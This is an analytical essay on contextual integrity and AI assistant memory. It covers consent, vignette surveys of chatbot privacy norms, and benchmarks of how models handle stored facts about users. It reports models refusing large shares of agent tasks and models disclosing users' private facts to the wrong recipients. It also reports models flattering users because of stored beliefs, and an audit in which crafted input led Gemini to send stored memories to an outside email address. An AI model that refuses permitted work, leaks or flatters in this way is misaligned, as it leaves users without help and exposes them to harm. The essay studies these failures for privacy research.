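In lecture slides, Nissenbaum (2013) lists examples of transmission principles: consent, coercion, theft, buying, selling, confidentiality, stewardship, with a warrant, surreptitiously. Nissenbaum notes that the list could go on indefinitely. Consent is thus one possible value of one of the five parts of contextual integrity. The two standards differ over whether consent is enough to make a flow appropriate and whether a flow can be appropriate without it.

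The logic makes it possible to state exactly what role consent plays. Datta and colleagues give a sample rule under which a hospital may send a patient's health information to someone only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has previously consented. Consent is sufficient under this rule but not necessary, because a doctor treating the patient can receive the information without it. For psychotherapy notes, consent is necessary outside the exceptions, but it may not be sufficient, because another negative norm could still block the flow. When a court issues a warrant, consent is neither necessary nor sufficient.

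The main disagreement about consent is whether it is sufficient to make a flow appropriate. Few people think it is always necessary. The GDPR provides five other legal grounds for processing personal data, and a tax office would get very little information if it needed everyone's permission.

The argument for yes is that Ana knows her own life, so if she wants her employer to know about her depression, a theory that forbids it looks paternalistic. Contextual integrity often leads to the same answer, because in many settings, such as friendship, the norm is that people decide for themselves what to tell. A supporter of consent could go further and argue that every setting should have that norm.

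Secret ballots are a good reason to doubt that consent is enough to make a flow appropriate. Many democracies prevent voters from proving how they voted, even willingly, because anyone who can prove it can be bribed or threatened. One person's consent changes everyone else's position. Similarly, if job applicants could attach a clean mental health record, employers would start to wonder about those who didn't, and Ana would lose out because other people consented, even though she had disclosed nothing.

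Patients sign consent forms for surgery without fully understanding them, and most people accept this. Nissenbaum's explanation is that patients rely much less on the form than on the doctor's long training, the licensing boards, the professional codes and the medical system's interest in their health. Online, people have only the agreement to rely on. A supporter of consent could answer that a click would be enough if AI companies built similar safeguards. That may be right, but those safeguards would be norms about what a company may do with Ana's diagnosis, whatever she clicked.

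### What memory does to the five parts

When Ana tells her assistant about her depression, the flow is easy to describe. The flow is harder to describe when the assistant looks up its note six months later to help with her CV, because nobody else has learned anything yet.

#### Is recall a flow?

On the 2006 model, looking up a stored fact apparently doesn't count as a flow. As Radics presents it, each agent has a stock of knowledge, and a message adds its contents to the recipient's stock. In symbols, k′ = k ∪ (q × content(m)), where q is now the agent who receives the message m, and k and k′ record what every agent knows before and after it. Looking up a fact adds nothing to the stock, so no norm about sending applies. The update also can't represent forgetting, because it only adds knowledge. Taken literally, the model would give no grounds for objecting to a travel plan that opens with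 remarks on Ana's mood.

Nissenbaum's 2011 essay suggests a broader view. It criticises large companies for letting personal data pass freely between their subsidiaries, and argues that they should divide their holdings by social context, regardless of who owns each unit. If data can flow from a company's clinic to its shop, it can presumably flow from Ana's health chats to her job hunt within one assistant. Thornton and colleagues' system makes a similar distinction. It treats a doctor doing administrative work as a different party, who can't open records reserved for doctors. On this approach, Ana's agent has several roles, and recalling a fact passes it from one role to another.

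One could also look for a physical transfer, such as the application copying a note from storage into the model's context. Thornton and colleagues treat the document store as the sender in every flow. This gives software a definite moment to check, but the answer then depends on how the assistant is built. An assistant that always kept all of Ana's messages in its context would never retrieve anything, yet its remarks about her mood would be just as unwelcome. A third approach is to have norms about use as well as sending, as HIPAA does and as the logic of Datta and colleagues allows.

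The account based on roles seems the best of these, because it fits how people judge each other. If Ana's doctor were also her neighbour and brought up her depression at a residents' meeting to explain why Ana wanted less noise, the doctor would be wrong to use that knowledge there, whoever else was in the room. But using information from one role in another can't be wrong in itself. Ana wants her weekly plan to leave room for therapy, which a strict division between health and scheduling would prevent. Each use across roles needs a norm, and somebody has to decide what roles an agent has.

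#### Recipient, sender or channel?

A phone line is only a channel. It carries a patient's words to the doctor and keeps nothing, so the patient hasn't told the phone company about their illness. But an agent that stores a note has received the information, and if it later decides by itself to put that information into an application, it also acts as a sender. If Ana reads the draft and sends it herself, she is the sender, and the agent is more like a secretary who suggested a paragraph.

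Calling the agent a recipient can mislead, though, because it leaves out the company behind it. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) summarises a June 2026 discussion, with Nissenbaum on the panel, about how agents affect the theory. A recurring point was that the word "agent" can obscure who is acting, whose interests they serve and where the data goes. It is safer to name everyone who could read the fact afterwards. For Ana's remark, that means the provider, any staff who review chats, and any outside service the agent consults.

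#### Where does time go?

None of the five parts of a flow is a date. This omission matters little when a doctor phones a specialist, but it becomes important when a note is kept for years. The symposium report mentions the gap in relation to AI predictions about people, but the gap also affects memories that simply store information.

Roles can account for some changes over time. In the logic of Datta and colleagues, the recipient must be the patient's doctor at the moment of sending, so a doctor Ana left last year no longer qualifies. Their sample consent rule is looser, requiring only that the patient agreed at some earlier time to this sender giving this type of information to this recipient. The rule is specific enough that a general agreement to let an assistant remember helpful things would not meet it. But consent given ten years ago would count as much as consent given this morning,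 even if the patient had since changed her mind. The same article describes an opt-out rule which requires that the customer had the chance to refuse and has not done so since. An agent with memory would need a similar clause about later refusal wherever it relies on consent.

The fact also changes. "Ana is in treatment for depression" may be true in March but out of date by November, when the treatment is part of her medical history and she may feel differently about who should know about it. The transmission principle could account for this with conditions such as "while she is in treatment" or "until the table is booked".

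An agent's memory tends to lose these conditions. The note in the earlier example, "Ana is in treatment for depression; mornings are hard", records the subject and the information, but not why Ana mentioned it or who she would have wanted to know about it. An agent that finds the note later has two of the five parts and must guess the others.

### Does the theory favour custom?

Contextual integrity judges new practices against norms taken from existing ones, so it can look like a defence of whatever people are used to. Radics records the objection as it stood in 2004, which was that the theory might block useful changes and lose the power to criticise existing practice. The worry is serious because some established norms were bad. Doctors once commonly kept a cancer diagnosis from the patient while telling the family, and anyone who judged by custom alone would have sided with the doctors.

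Nissenbaum replies by separating what people do from what they ought to do. Norms have various grounds and change over time and from place to place. Custom only means that whoever proposes a new norm has to make the case for it. The old and new norms are then judged by the same values and purposes. Not telling patients they have cancer fails that comparison, because patients who don't know their diagnosis can't decide about their treatment. So the theory can reject a custom, and it could also approve something new, such as an agent that plans a week around therapy.

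This reply makes hard cases depend on weighing values, and there is no scale for weighing them. Two careful people could agree on all five parts of a flow and on the list of values, and still disagree about whether the flow is appropriate. Nissenbaum (2007) offers the theory as a framework for evaluating flows, without claiming to define privacy completely, so perhaps nobody should expect a formula. But a company can more easily get the answer it wants by weighing values than by applying a fixed rule.

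Companies can also try to change the custom itself. At the 2026 symposium, the computer scientist Noah Apthorpe described "context gaming", in which an organisation shapes what people expect, or uses misleading design, so that a questionable flow looks normal. If this succeeds for long enough, the presumption begins to protect the flow it should have stopped. Nissenbaum's reply still applies, because a manufactured custom must serve the purposes of the context like any other, but it helps only if someone thinks to check. At the same meeting, Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty presented interviews with nineteen high school students, most of whom were generally comfortable with how school software handled their academic data. But the students had to use the software, so their comfort may have reflected a norm, or they may have just got used to having no choice.

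## What do surveys show about the flows people accept?

To apply contextual integrity, we need to know the norms, and the obvious way to find them is to ask people. If a survey asks whether health information is private, one person will picture a doctor reading it and another will picture a boss, so they will be answering different questions. Researchers therefore describe a whole flow, including who receives the information and why, and ask whether it would be acceptable.

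### How a vignette survey works

The usual tool is the factorial vignette, a short scenario whose details a computer picks at random from fixed lists. Here is a reworded example of the kind that Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, showed to users of ChatGPT:

> An American insurance company has your ChatGPT conversations about your health and will use them to personalise its advertising. Nobody told you that anyone was collecting your data. Whoever shared the conversations left in the details that identify you.

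A computer built each scenario by picking details from lists. One scenario might involve a hospital in China, conversations about work and a request for consent. Participants scored each scenario they saw from 0 to 100 for how appropriate it was. The lists allowed 10,080 different scenarios, far more than anyone could rate. But because the computer picks each detail independently, scenarios with an insurance company are, on average, like those with a hospital in every other respect. If the insurance scenarios score clearly lower, the insurance company is the likely reason.

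A regression makes all of these comparisons at once. In words, the model is:

score = baseline + recipient + location + purpose + content + notice + anonymity + identifying details + person + error

The baseline is the average score for one reference scenario. In this survey it was an American hospital receiving all of someone's conversations, anonymised and without identifying details, to improve people's experience of AI, after the person had been asked for consent. Each of the next seven terms is how many points the score changes when that detail differs from the reference. The "person" term allows for people who give everything a low score. For the insurance company above, the model starts from Tran and colleagues' baseline of 41.4, adds 0.3 for the recipient and subtracts 0.7 for advertising, 0.4 for health conversations, 4.2 for the lack of notice, 1.4 for the lack of anonymity and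 2.0 for the identifying details, which gives a predicted score of 33.

Every estimate comes with a standard error, which indicates how much the estimate would typically vary if the researchers repeated the survey with other people. As a rule of thumb, an effect smaller than twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

In *Measuring Privacy* (2016), Martin and Nissenbaum used factorial vignettes to study contextual integrity. They describe the study in the subtitle as a test "using context to expose confounding variables", meaning things that respondents silently assume, such as who will see the health information. In 2018, Noah Apthorpe and colleagues used contextual integrity to find out people's norms for information flows in smart homes, such as from a thermostat to its manufacturer.

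Julia Bernd and co-authors surveyed 761 people in the US about smart-home bystanders, meaning people who spend time in a home whose devices belong to someone else. Their vignettes covered domestic workers, people in shared housing, overnight guests and Airbnb visitors. Acceptance depended most on who received the data and what they wanted it for. People also found it more acceptable to share a log of someone's interactions with a device than to share audio or video. These findings are roughly what contextual integrity predicts, which makes the results for chatbots surprising.

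### Three hundred ChatGPT users

Tran and colleagues recruited 300 American adults who used ChatGPT at least once a month. Each person rated 30 vignettes, which gave 9,000 scores for appropriateness and another 9,000 for how much the use would concern them. There were seven kinds of recipient, including a charity and a government agency, and eight purposes, from fighting terrorism to studying the risks of AI. These are some of the estimated effects on appropriateness:

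| Change to the scenario | Effect on score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody informs the user, instead of asking for consent | −4.15 | 0.76 |
| Someone informs the user, instead of asking for consent | −0.37 | 0.71 |
| Identifying details stay in | −2.03 | 0.59 |
| The conversations are not anonymous | −1.36 | 0.58 |
| An insurance company receives them, not a hospital | +0.32 | 1.12 |
| The purpose is advertising, not better AI | −0.71 | 1.17 |
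| They are about health, not everything | −0.44 | 0.86 |

Only the first, third and fourth effects are large enough to distinguish from chance. No recipient, purpose or type of conversation made a detectable difference, and neither did location.

The published results contain some misprints. The effects of China and the EU on appropriateness repeat, digit for digit, those of a technology company and a university computer scientist, so they are unreliable. (The separate results for concern show no clear effect of location either.) For informing the user, the printed t value (the estimate divided by its standard error) is −5.42, but −0.37 divided by 0.71 is −0.52, which fits the printed p value of 0.60. A p value of 0.60 means that a difference at least this large would turn up in about 60% of such surveys even if asking were no better than informing. For anonymity, the table gives a p value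 below 0.001, but the t value of −2.36 implies about 0.02, so the evidence is weaker than the printed p value suggests.

### Does the recipient really not matter?

*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of what happens when people tell assistants about a disability, cites Tran and colleagues' result as showing that procedural safeguards mattered more than the recipient's trustworthiness. If that is right, it poses some difficulty for contextual integrity, which predicts that people will distinguish a hospital from an insurance company, and mental health assessment from advertising.

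The survey was large enough to detect a large difference. Its standard errors make it unlikely that any recipient, purpose or type of conversation changes the average score by more than about four points from the baseline. The result is therefore evidence against strong context effects on the average score.

But contextual integrity is mostly about how the details of a flow fit together, and averages can hide that. Suppose people gave a score of 50 to a hospital assessing mental health and to a technology company training AI models, but only 25 if the two swapped purposes. Each recipient and each purpose would then average 37.5, and the regression would show no effect of either, even though the right combination doubled the score. Tran and colleagues did not test combinations of recipient and purpose, and they acknowledge that their method can't isolate more complex flows without a greater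 risk of false positives. The effects are unlikely to cancel exactly across seven recipients and eight purposes, though, so this probably explains only part of the result.

The choice of scenarios may explain more. In every scenario, an organisation the user did not choose gets a batch of the user's conversations. None has Ana's agent sending her new doctor the facts the doctor needs. A supporter of contextual integrity could say that all 10,080 scenarios break the same norm, that what someone tells an assistant stays with the assistant. That would explain why people disliked a charity receiving their chats about as much as an insurance company doing so. The average score of 37.6 fits this reading. Even with the most favourable recipient, purpose and type of conversation, and every safeguard in place, the predicted score is only about 45, still below the midpoint.

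Participants may also have skimmed. Each vignette was nearly sixty words long, which takes about 14 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. When the researchers made people in a pilot spend at least five seconds on each one, they were surprised that the survey took notably longer, presumably because many people had been moving on sooner. They dropped the rule because participants disliked it, and instead excluded anyone who finished the whole survey in under nine minutes. Skimming would shrink every effect, however, so it doesn't explain why notice made a measurable difference and the recipient did not. About a quarter of the vignettes also contradicted themselves, because the computer chose anonymity and identifying details separately and could describe conversations as anonymised but still containing those details.

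Other answers in the same survey differ a lot by context. Tran and colleagues asked how willing people would be to give a chatbot access to their data in return for more personal answers. Average willingness was 62.9 out of 100 for their chatbot history, 34.9 for their search history, 21.4 for their device and 16.6 for their email. Respondents were close to neutral about using their chat history to improve search results (47.7) and product recommendations (46.9), but against using it to make their social media posts more popular (26.6).

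These gaps are much bigger than any in the vignettes. Participants saw these options side by side, which encourages people to draw distinctions, and the researchers added the questions after registering their original plan. Still, people who rate email 46 points below chat history, for the same chatbot and the same benefit, seem to care which information goes where. When seven details change at once in a vignette about strangers, the same people may fall back on a general dislike of sharing.

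### Notice seems to matter more than choice

The vignettes suggest that people object to secrecy. Scores fell by about four points when the user was not informed, but they were almost as high when the user was only informed as when the user was asked. Given the standard error, asking rather than informing is unlikely to raise scores by more than about two points.

Taken at face value, these results support the notice half of notice-and-consent. They fit the American approach of posting a notice and letting people object better than they fit European law, which treats active consent as essential. They suggest that people would find a company that turned memory on by default and clearly told everyone about as acceptable as one that asked first.

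This result is open to doubt because participants were told that someone asked for consent before collecting the data, but not what the user answered. The wording would also fit a user who refused and had their conversations shared anyway. In addition, the request was about collecting the data, while participants judged a later transfer to somebody else. A better test would compare "you agreed to this transfer" with "you heard about this transfer and could not stop it", and people might well judge the two differently.

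The effect of notice is also small. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 31 points, so the four points for notice are about an eighth of the ordinary spread. Removing notice, anonymity and the deletion of identifying details together lowers the predicted score by only seven and a half points, from 41 to 34. A company that provided all three would do slightly better, but its users would still, on average, think the flow inappropriate. This is a problem for the view that asking is enough. Contextual integrity can accommodate the result more easily, because it treats consent, notice and anonymity as conditions on a flow, and it doesn't imply that a good condition makes a flow to the wrong recipient acceptable. But the same survey found no recipients that people considered clearly right or wrong, so it doesn't show that the theory's explanation is correct.

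### What people want from an agent's memory

Tran and colleagues' participants were judging the release of whole conversations to outsiders. An agent with memory more often reuses a fact for the person who supplied it, and people appear to be more relaxed about this. The survey's closest question to this was about letting a chatbot use past chats, and the average response was 62.9, well above the midpoint. The paper's abstract describes a uniform refusal to share data for better service, which is true of email, device and search history but not of chats. ChatGPT's memory can draw on both past chats and a connected Gmail account, and many people who are happy for it to use their chats would apparently object to it using their email.

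People can approve of memory in general without welcoming every use of it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) aims to help assistants use memories in the way people prefer. It draws on information from participants' own interactions with an AI assistant, which makes it more realistic than a vignette. But participants could edit their memory profiles first and were told to leave out sensitive information, so the memories were fairly harmless and would not have included something like Ana's depression. The paper sensibly warns that a predicted preference is not consent to keep or disclose anything, and that preferences learned from many people may not match what one user expects.

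*Before Bringing It Up* (2026) reports on interviews with users of AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as friends or role-play characters. Users objected when a companion returned to an experience they considered resolved, or brought something personal into an unrelated task. They were also frustrated when it failed to use what they had already told it. One wanted the companion to ask before using certain memories. Another cared more about being able to mark a memory as wrong or out of date, and didn't mention being asked each time. Most of the complaints were about whether a memory suited the conversation, though the interviews can't show how common these views are.

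A smart speaker that recalls something aloud may disclose it to other people in the room. In *Alexa, Do Not Say That in Front of my Boss!*, Warin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked 944 people in Germany and Singapore how a smart speaker should respond in various situations. The other people present, the location and the topic predicted answers better than respondents' personal traits did. Closeness to the user mattered for friends and family, but with a boss, the professional relationship made a difference regardless of closeness. For example, if Ana invites her manager to dinner and her speaker reminds her aloud about therapy, it discloses this to her manager even if the two are on friendly terms.

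#### What an agent may look up

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 205 people train an imaginary assistant and decide which data it could share with which app for a given request. According to *PrivacySIM* (2026), the study was set in 2049, and the requests ranged from planning a trip to banking and support during pregnancy. Participants could say yes or no permanently, or just for now and have the assistant ask again next time.

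Context made a clear difference. People would approve the use of their location for one app and purpose and refuse it for another, which is hard to explain if they care only about the type of information. This is better evidence for contextual integrity than Tran and colleagues' vignettes, perhaps because participants were judging the data an assistant would request for a particular task. When Ana wants a taxi, it is obvious why the taxi app needs her location.

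When participants in Wu and colleagues' study set permissions themselves, they often gave an agent too much access or too little. The researchers told them that the apps might be malicious or might collect more than they needed, so participants were probably more cautious than they would be with a real product presented as helpful.

#### What an agent may tell someone

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, studied messages that one person sends to another, sometimes through an AI agent. In one scenario, John tells Emily over Messenger about their friend Michael's family crisis, and Emily is competing with Michael for a job. Each participant took the role of the sender, the recipient or the person the message was about. Half of them learned that the sender's AI assistant would write and send the message.

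The researchers showed participants nine versions of John's message to Emily, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identification, which ranged from no clue about who the message concerned to the person's name. Participants answered yes or no to whether they would be comfortable with each version, rather than whether John should tell Emily. The study collected 14,850 answers from 169 participants across 60 scenarios.

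Participants accepted about half of the flows, even though all 60 scenarios came from a collection of flows that break privacy norms. *CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same answers, reports that acceptance fell from 74% for the vaguest anonymous version to 29% for the most detailed version that identified the person. Participants rejected all nine versions in only 13% of cases.

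Labelling a flow appropriate or inappropriate by its five parts can therefore be too crude. "Health information" covers both "Ana would like a quiet room" and "Ana is in treatment for depression", and people may accept sharing the first but not the second. Ana's agent can't protect her by leaving out her name, because the hotel has to know whose booking it is, but it can limit how much it tells the hotel about why she wants a quiet room.

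People were warier of messages that identified someone when an AI was involved, but they did not refuse more messages overall. When senders were sharing their own information, recipients were 28 to 30 percentage points less likely to accept versions that fully identified the sender if an AI assistant had sent them. Senders were about 24 points less likely to accept such messages about themselves, though the drop was clear only for the less detailed ones. Recipients were more willing to accept detail from an AI when the message was about somebody else and didn't identify them. The people the messages were about, who have the most to lose, showed no clear change.

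These percentages come from a follow-up analysis, and each of the six groups had only about 28 people, so a few unusual participants could have shifted them. The general finding that AI makes identification matter more is better supported, because it held in the main analysis for messages about the sender and for messages about others. Norms for human messages therefore don't transfer unchanged to agents. If Ana mentions her sister's name to a friend, the friend may think nothing of it, but might find the same sentence strange coming from Ana's software.

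In all of these scenarios, a person receives the message. But an agent booking a table may be dealing with the restaurant's agent, which could store the information and use it with the next customer. People's reactions to Messenger conversations are a poor guide to whether they would accept that.

### When people accept what they can't refuse

People who say in a survey that they are comfortable with a flow might approve of it, or they might have given up objecting. The difference matters for contextual integrity because only approval is good evidence of a norm.

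Chanenson and Chetty interviewed students whose school software was compulsory. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider recount that these students often assumed anything a school had chosen must be safe, which the researchers call a "school halo effect". A student who has never been able to refuse, and who trusts the school to have checked, has not really judged the flow.

Compulsion hadn't made the students indifferent, though. They were happier for their parents to see their data than for their teachers to, and much less happy for other students to see it. About half felt uneasy about software that tracked their devices or monitored their behaviour. The school imposed this monitoring too, so if the students had simply given up, one would expect them to accept it along with the other data collection. They seem to have thought that data collected for schoolwork should be used for schoolwork, which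 is a norm, although the halo may have made them too ready to believe that it was.

Trust can distort people's answers even when nobody feels forced. Stenger and Feng interviewed seven college athletes whose teams track data such as sleep, injuries and training load. The athletes were more positive about sharing data on sleep and nutrition than on injuries and setbacks. The researchers worry that athletes who trust their coaches may justify the tracking after the fact, including parts they would otherwise see as violations. Athletes who want to be picked for the team also have a reason not to complain.

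A vignette survey of 598 people about AI inferences and predictions unexpectedly found that people who felt more resigned about their data judged the flows less appropriate. Believing they couldn't prevent such flows had not led them to approve of them. If this holds more widely, asking people whether a flow is appropriate separates approval from resignation better than observing what they put up with.

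People who use a chatbot don't necessarily accept what the company does with their conversations. In Tran and colleagues' survey, 47% had asked ChatGPT for advice on health or wellness and about a quarter had used it for mental health support, yet respondents on average doubted that their chats would stay private. A company could cite the first two figures as evidence that its users accept its practices, and the usual American version of notice-and-consent would largely support that argument because it treats continued use as consent. But someone who needs help and can't get a therapist's appointment for six weeks may use the chatbot while thinking that the company shouldn't keep the conversation.

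Researchers could separate approval from resignation by asking people both whether a flow is appropriate and whether they would stop it if doing so had no drawbacks. They could also compare people who had a real alternative with people who didn't, such as employees whose company lets them turn an agent's memory off and employees whose company requires it. If people without an alternative accepted the same flow more readily, some of that acceptance would probably be resignation. The timing of the survey also matters because people who have had memory on by default for several years may find it hard to say what they would have chosen.

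## Do models bring up only the memories that fit the task?

Suppose Ana agreed, when she turned memory on, that her agent could use what it remembered in later tasks. Her consent then covers the agent mentioning her depression in a job application to explain a gap in her CV. Contextual integrity rules this out because an employer is the wrong recipient for a diagnosis.

Whichever standard we prefer, a language model has to apply it when writing the letter. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) argues that a system should keep and enforce the limits under which a fact was shared, instead of retrieving whatever is closest in meaning to the request. Today's assistants usually include their notes about the user in the model's prompt and rely on the model to leave out those that don't fit the task. Researchers have built several tests of how well models do this.

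### From single secrets to whole lives

The early tests were simple. ConfAIde, from 2023, tested whether models respected social norms when handling something a person had disclosed in conversation. GPT-4 revealed private information 39% of the time. Thornton and colleagues describe PrivacyLens, from 2024, as moving from judgement to action. It gave a model the record of an agent's work so far, such as the emails the agent had read, and examined what the model wrote next.

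Tests of this kind typically involved one secret to protect and one fact to pass on. But an assistant may store hundreds of facts about someone who has used it for a year, and a fact that one task needs can be inappropriate to share in another. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested models on full profiles of invented people.

CIMemories has ten profiles. A program made up each person's name, age and address, and a language model then invented details of three events in their life, such as a promotion, a bankruptcy or fertility treatment. It wrote seven details for each event in each of nine areas, including money, health and housing. That allows up to 189 facts per person (3 × 9 × 7), and the profiles average 147.

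Profiles have an average of 45.7 tasks, each consisting of a recipient and a purpose, such as applying to a bank officer for a loan or negotiating a lease with a landlord. One task is explaining gaps in an employment history to a potential employer, which is almost exactly what Ana wants to do. The model receives all the person's facts, in the format ChatGPT used for its memories in September 2025, and writes a message to the recipient. A second model checks which facts the message contains.

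For each task, some facts are necessary, some are inappropriate, and the rest don't count either way. An average task has about 7 necessary facts and about 84 inappropriate ones, so the model should leave out roughly twelve facts for each one it should include.

Completeness is the share of the necessary facts that the message conveys, averaged over tasks. The violation rate works fact by fact:

violation rate = facts the model reveals at least once where it should withhold them ÷ facts it should withhold at least once

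Neither number means much alone, since a model could avoid all violations by saying nothing, or reach perfect completeness by reciting the whole profile.

### Small risks add up

The violation rate counts a fact as soon as the model reveals it in one wrong place, however many times it kept quiet before. This is harsh but reasonable, since Ana can't take a disclosure back. If a model has a chance *p* of revealing a fact in one run, its chance of revealing it at least once in *n* independent runs is

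1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the model has a 5% chance of revealing the fact in each run, the chance that it does so at least once in five runs is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. The same formula applies to different messages. If Ana's agent writes 40 messages and each has a 1% chance of mentioning her depression to the wrong person, there is a 33% chance that at least one does.

For example, GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. When Mireshghallah and colleagues ran every task five times, it reached 25.1%. If all facts were equally likely to leak, a rate of 9.6% in one run would imply about 40% over five, so some facts must have leaked repeatedly while most never leaked. Still, repeating identical requests more than doubled the rate, so what GPT-5 disclosed depended partly on chance.

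A rate of 25.1% does not mean that a quarter of the messages leaked. Five runs of about 46 tasks make some 230 messages per person, and a quarter of the facts got out somewhere among them. These are the results for all eight models over five runs:

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
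| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

Mireshghallah and colleagues see a trade-off between preventing leaks and conveying necessary facts. GPT-4o fits this pattern, since it leaked the least and conveyed the fewest facts that recipients needed. But GPT-5 conveyed almost as many necessary facts as Qwen-3 with little more than a third of the violations, and Mistral did badly on both measures. A model can evidently leak less without just saying less.

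Some of the leaked facts were plainly irrelevant to the task. GPT-5 and Qwen-3 between them wrote a loan application that described the applicant's weight loss and a message to an emergency room that listed a withheld bonus. More often, the models chose the right area of someone's life but shared too much of it. GPT-5 gave a university's financial aid office 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed, along with 14.3% of those it should not have had. A model that does this might keep Ana's diagnosis from an employer but tell a new doctor far more about her mental health than the appointment requires.

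The risk also grows as an agent stores more memories. In a separate experiment on five profiles, Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the number of necessary facts fixed and increased the number of inappropriate ones. GPT-5's violations rose steadily, while its completeness stayed the same. So an agent can reveal more inappropriate information the longer someone uses it, even if the model never changes.

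### Models from 2026

Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested fifteen newer models as agents with access to a user's calendar, messages, shopping list and other apps. The facts were in open apps rather than stored memory, but the agent faced the same choice about what to pass on. In one task, the user wants to send a colleague the office supplies from a shopping list that also contains personal items.

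Twelve of the fifteen models leaked something in more than half of the 117 tasks. Rates differed widely between companies. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 14% of the tasks it attempted, GPT-5.4 in 32% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98%. GPT-5.4 refused 42% of the tasks, so its leak rate over all tasks, 19%, understates how often it leaked when it attempted one. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked most often but was also the best at including the information that recipients needed, which it did in 97% of tasks, so a buyer who compared agents only on task completion would have chosen it.

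These rates allow the models to be compared, but they don't predict how often agents would leak an ordinary user's information, because an automated search had selected tasks likely to cause leaks. Some of the verdicts are also debatable. In a smaller trial where agents operated the apps on screen, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check a to-do list and message the remaining items to Nora, who wanted a status update. Nothing on the list was ticked off, so the agent sent her all twelve items, including the vet and the dry cleaner. A thoughtful assistant would have guessed that Nora only wanted the work items. But the agent did what the user literally asked, and a supporter of consent could argue that the user had authorised it.

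Commercial assistants are harder to test because outsiders can't see everything they store. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, audited five of them in June and July 2026 using accounts for invented people. As a proof of concept, they got Gemini to disclose stored facts to an outside email recipient, with a leakage rate of 31.9%. They appear to have used specially crafted input, so the result is better evidence about Gemini's resistance to attack than about its judgement in ordinary tasks.

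### When only the user reads the answer

A memory can be out of place even if it never leaves the conversation, as when Ana's travel plan opens with remarks on her mood. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 500 questions, each paired with a short list of memories. Of these, 200 test whether a memory from one part of the user's life wrongly affects the answer to a question about another. Another 200 test whether a stored belief makes the model agree with the user when it should answer objectively. The last 100 require the model to use a memory, so it can't score well by ignoring all of them.

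The median model of the eighteen failed on 53% of the questions about unrelated parts of life and about 97% of those about beliefs. The failures on beliefs mostly involve flattery rather than privacy, but they show that a memory can be on topic and still spoil the answer. Leaks between areas were most frequent from education into health, where memories of someone's schooling distorted answers to medical questions 61% of the time.

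Again, the test is hard by design. A search program kept the questions that a few other models failed most often, and a model failed a question if any one of its three answers was bad, so a model with a 22% chance of giving a bad answer each time would fail 53% of the questions. The memories still seem to cause the failures, because failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of their previous level when Pulipaka and colleagues randomly swapped the memories between questions.

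| Model | Lets an unrelated memory intrude | Fails to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 4% |

GPT-4o holds back memories here, as it did in CIMemories. Claude Opus 4.5 used nearly every helpful memory and included an unrelated one on fewer than a fifth of these hard questions. That result is more useful than GPT-5.2's for someone like Ana, who wants her agent to remember her therapy when it plans her week.

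### Who decided what was inappropriate?

The violation rates in CIMemories depend on labels that GPT-5 made, with no human labelling. A single profile could need up to 9,261 judgements, one for each pairing of 189 facts with 49 tasks. Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-5 make these judgements while playing three characters based on Alan Westin's surveys of attitudes to privacy: a fundamentalist who distrusts organisations that ask for data, a pragmatist who weighs the benefits against the intrusion, and someone unconcerned about privacy. GPT-5 gave ten answers as each character, and a label counted only if all the answers agreed.

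Requiring unanimity makes the failures harder to excuse. If even the unconcerned character would leave weight loss out of a loan application, few real people would defend including it. But the rule also leaves about 56 of a person's 147 facts unscored in an average task, presumably the ones people disagree about. A model could therefore get a perfect score and still judge poorly whether to tell Ana's new manager why she wants Thursday afternoons off.

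GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, and it had the second-lowest violation rate. That rate may be low partly because GPT-5 was tested against its own labels.

The model that checked the messages also applied a strict standard, counting a fact as revealed only if the message explicitly stated its entire value. "I took time off because of depression" would count, but "I took time off for my mental health" probably wouldn't, although an employer would draw much the same conclusion. The true violation rates may therefore be higher. Completeness may be higher too, since a message that rounds someone's income might get no credit for mentioning it.

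Memories can even shape a message that never mentions them. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to guess which of one invented user's memories Claude Opus 4.6 had seen, based on the model's routine messages. The classifier did clearly better than chance. The tests above cover only facts that someone put into memory or an app. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) is about secrets that emerge only when an agent combines information from several sessions.

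### Do these tests measure contextual integrity?

Some specialists in contextual integrity think that AI researchers use the theory's vocabulary without its substance. *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) reviewed nine projects that applied the theory to language models, including ConfAIde and PrivacyLens. It checked whether each project treated privacy as the appropriate flow of information, judged flows by social norms, described all five parts of a flow, and examined whether the norms themselves were justified.

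In their view, none of the nine judged flows by actual social norms or examined whether the rules they used instead were justified. ConfAIde fell short on every point, partly because its scenarios gave only the type of information, who collected it and why. PrivacyLens described all five parts of each flow, but measured "leakage" and took its norms from laws and surveys.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that neither of these can stand in for a norm. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy. Patients may not want their doctor to report certain diseases to the authorities, but the duty to report serves public health. They also point out that rewording a question can change a model's answer, and that none of the projects had allowed for this.

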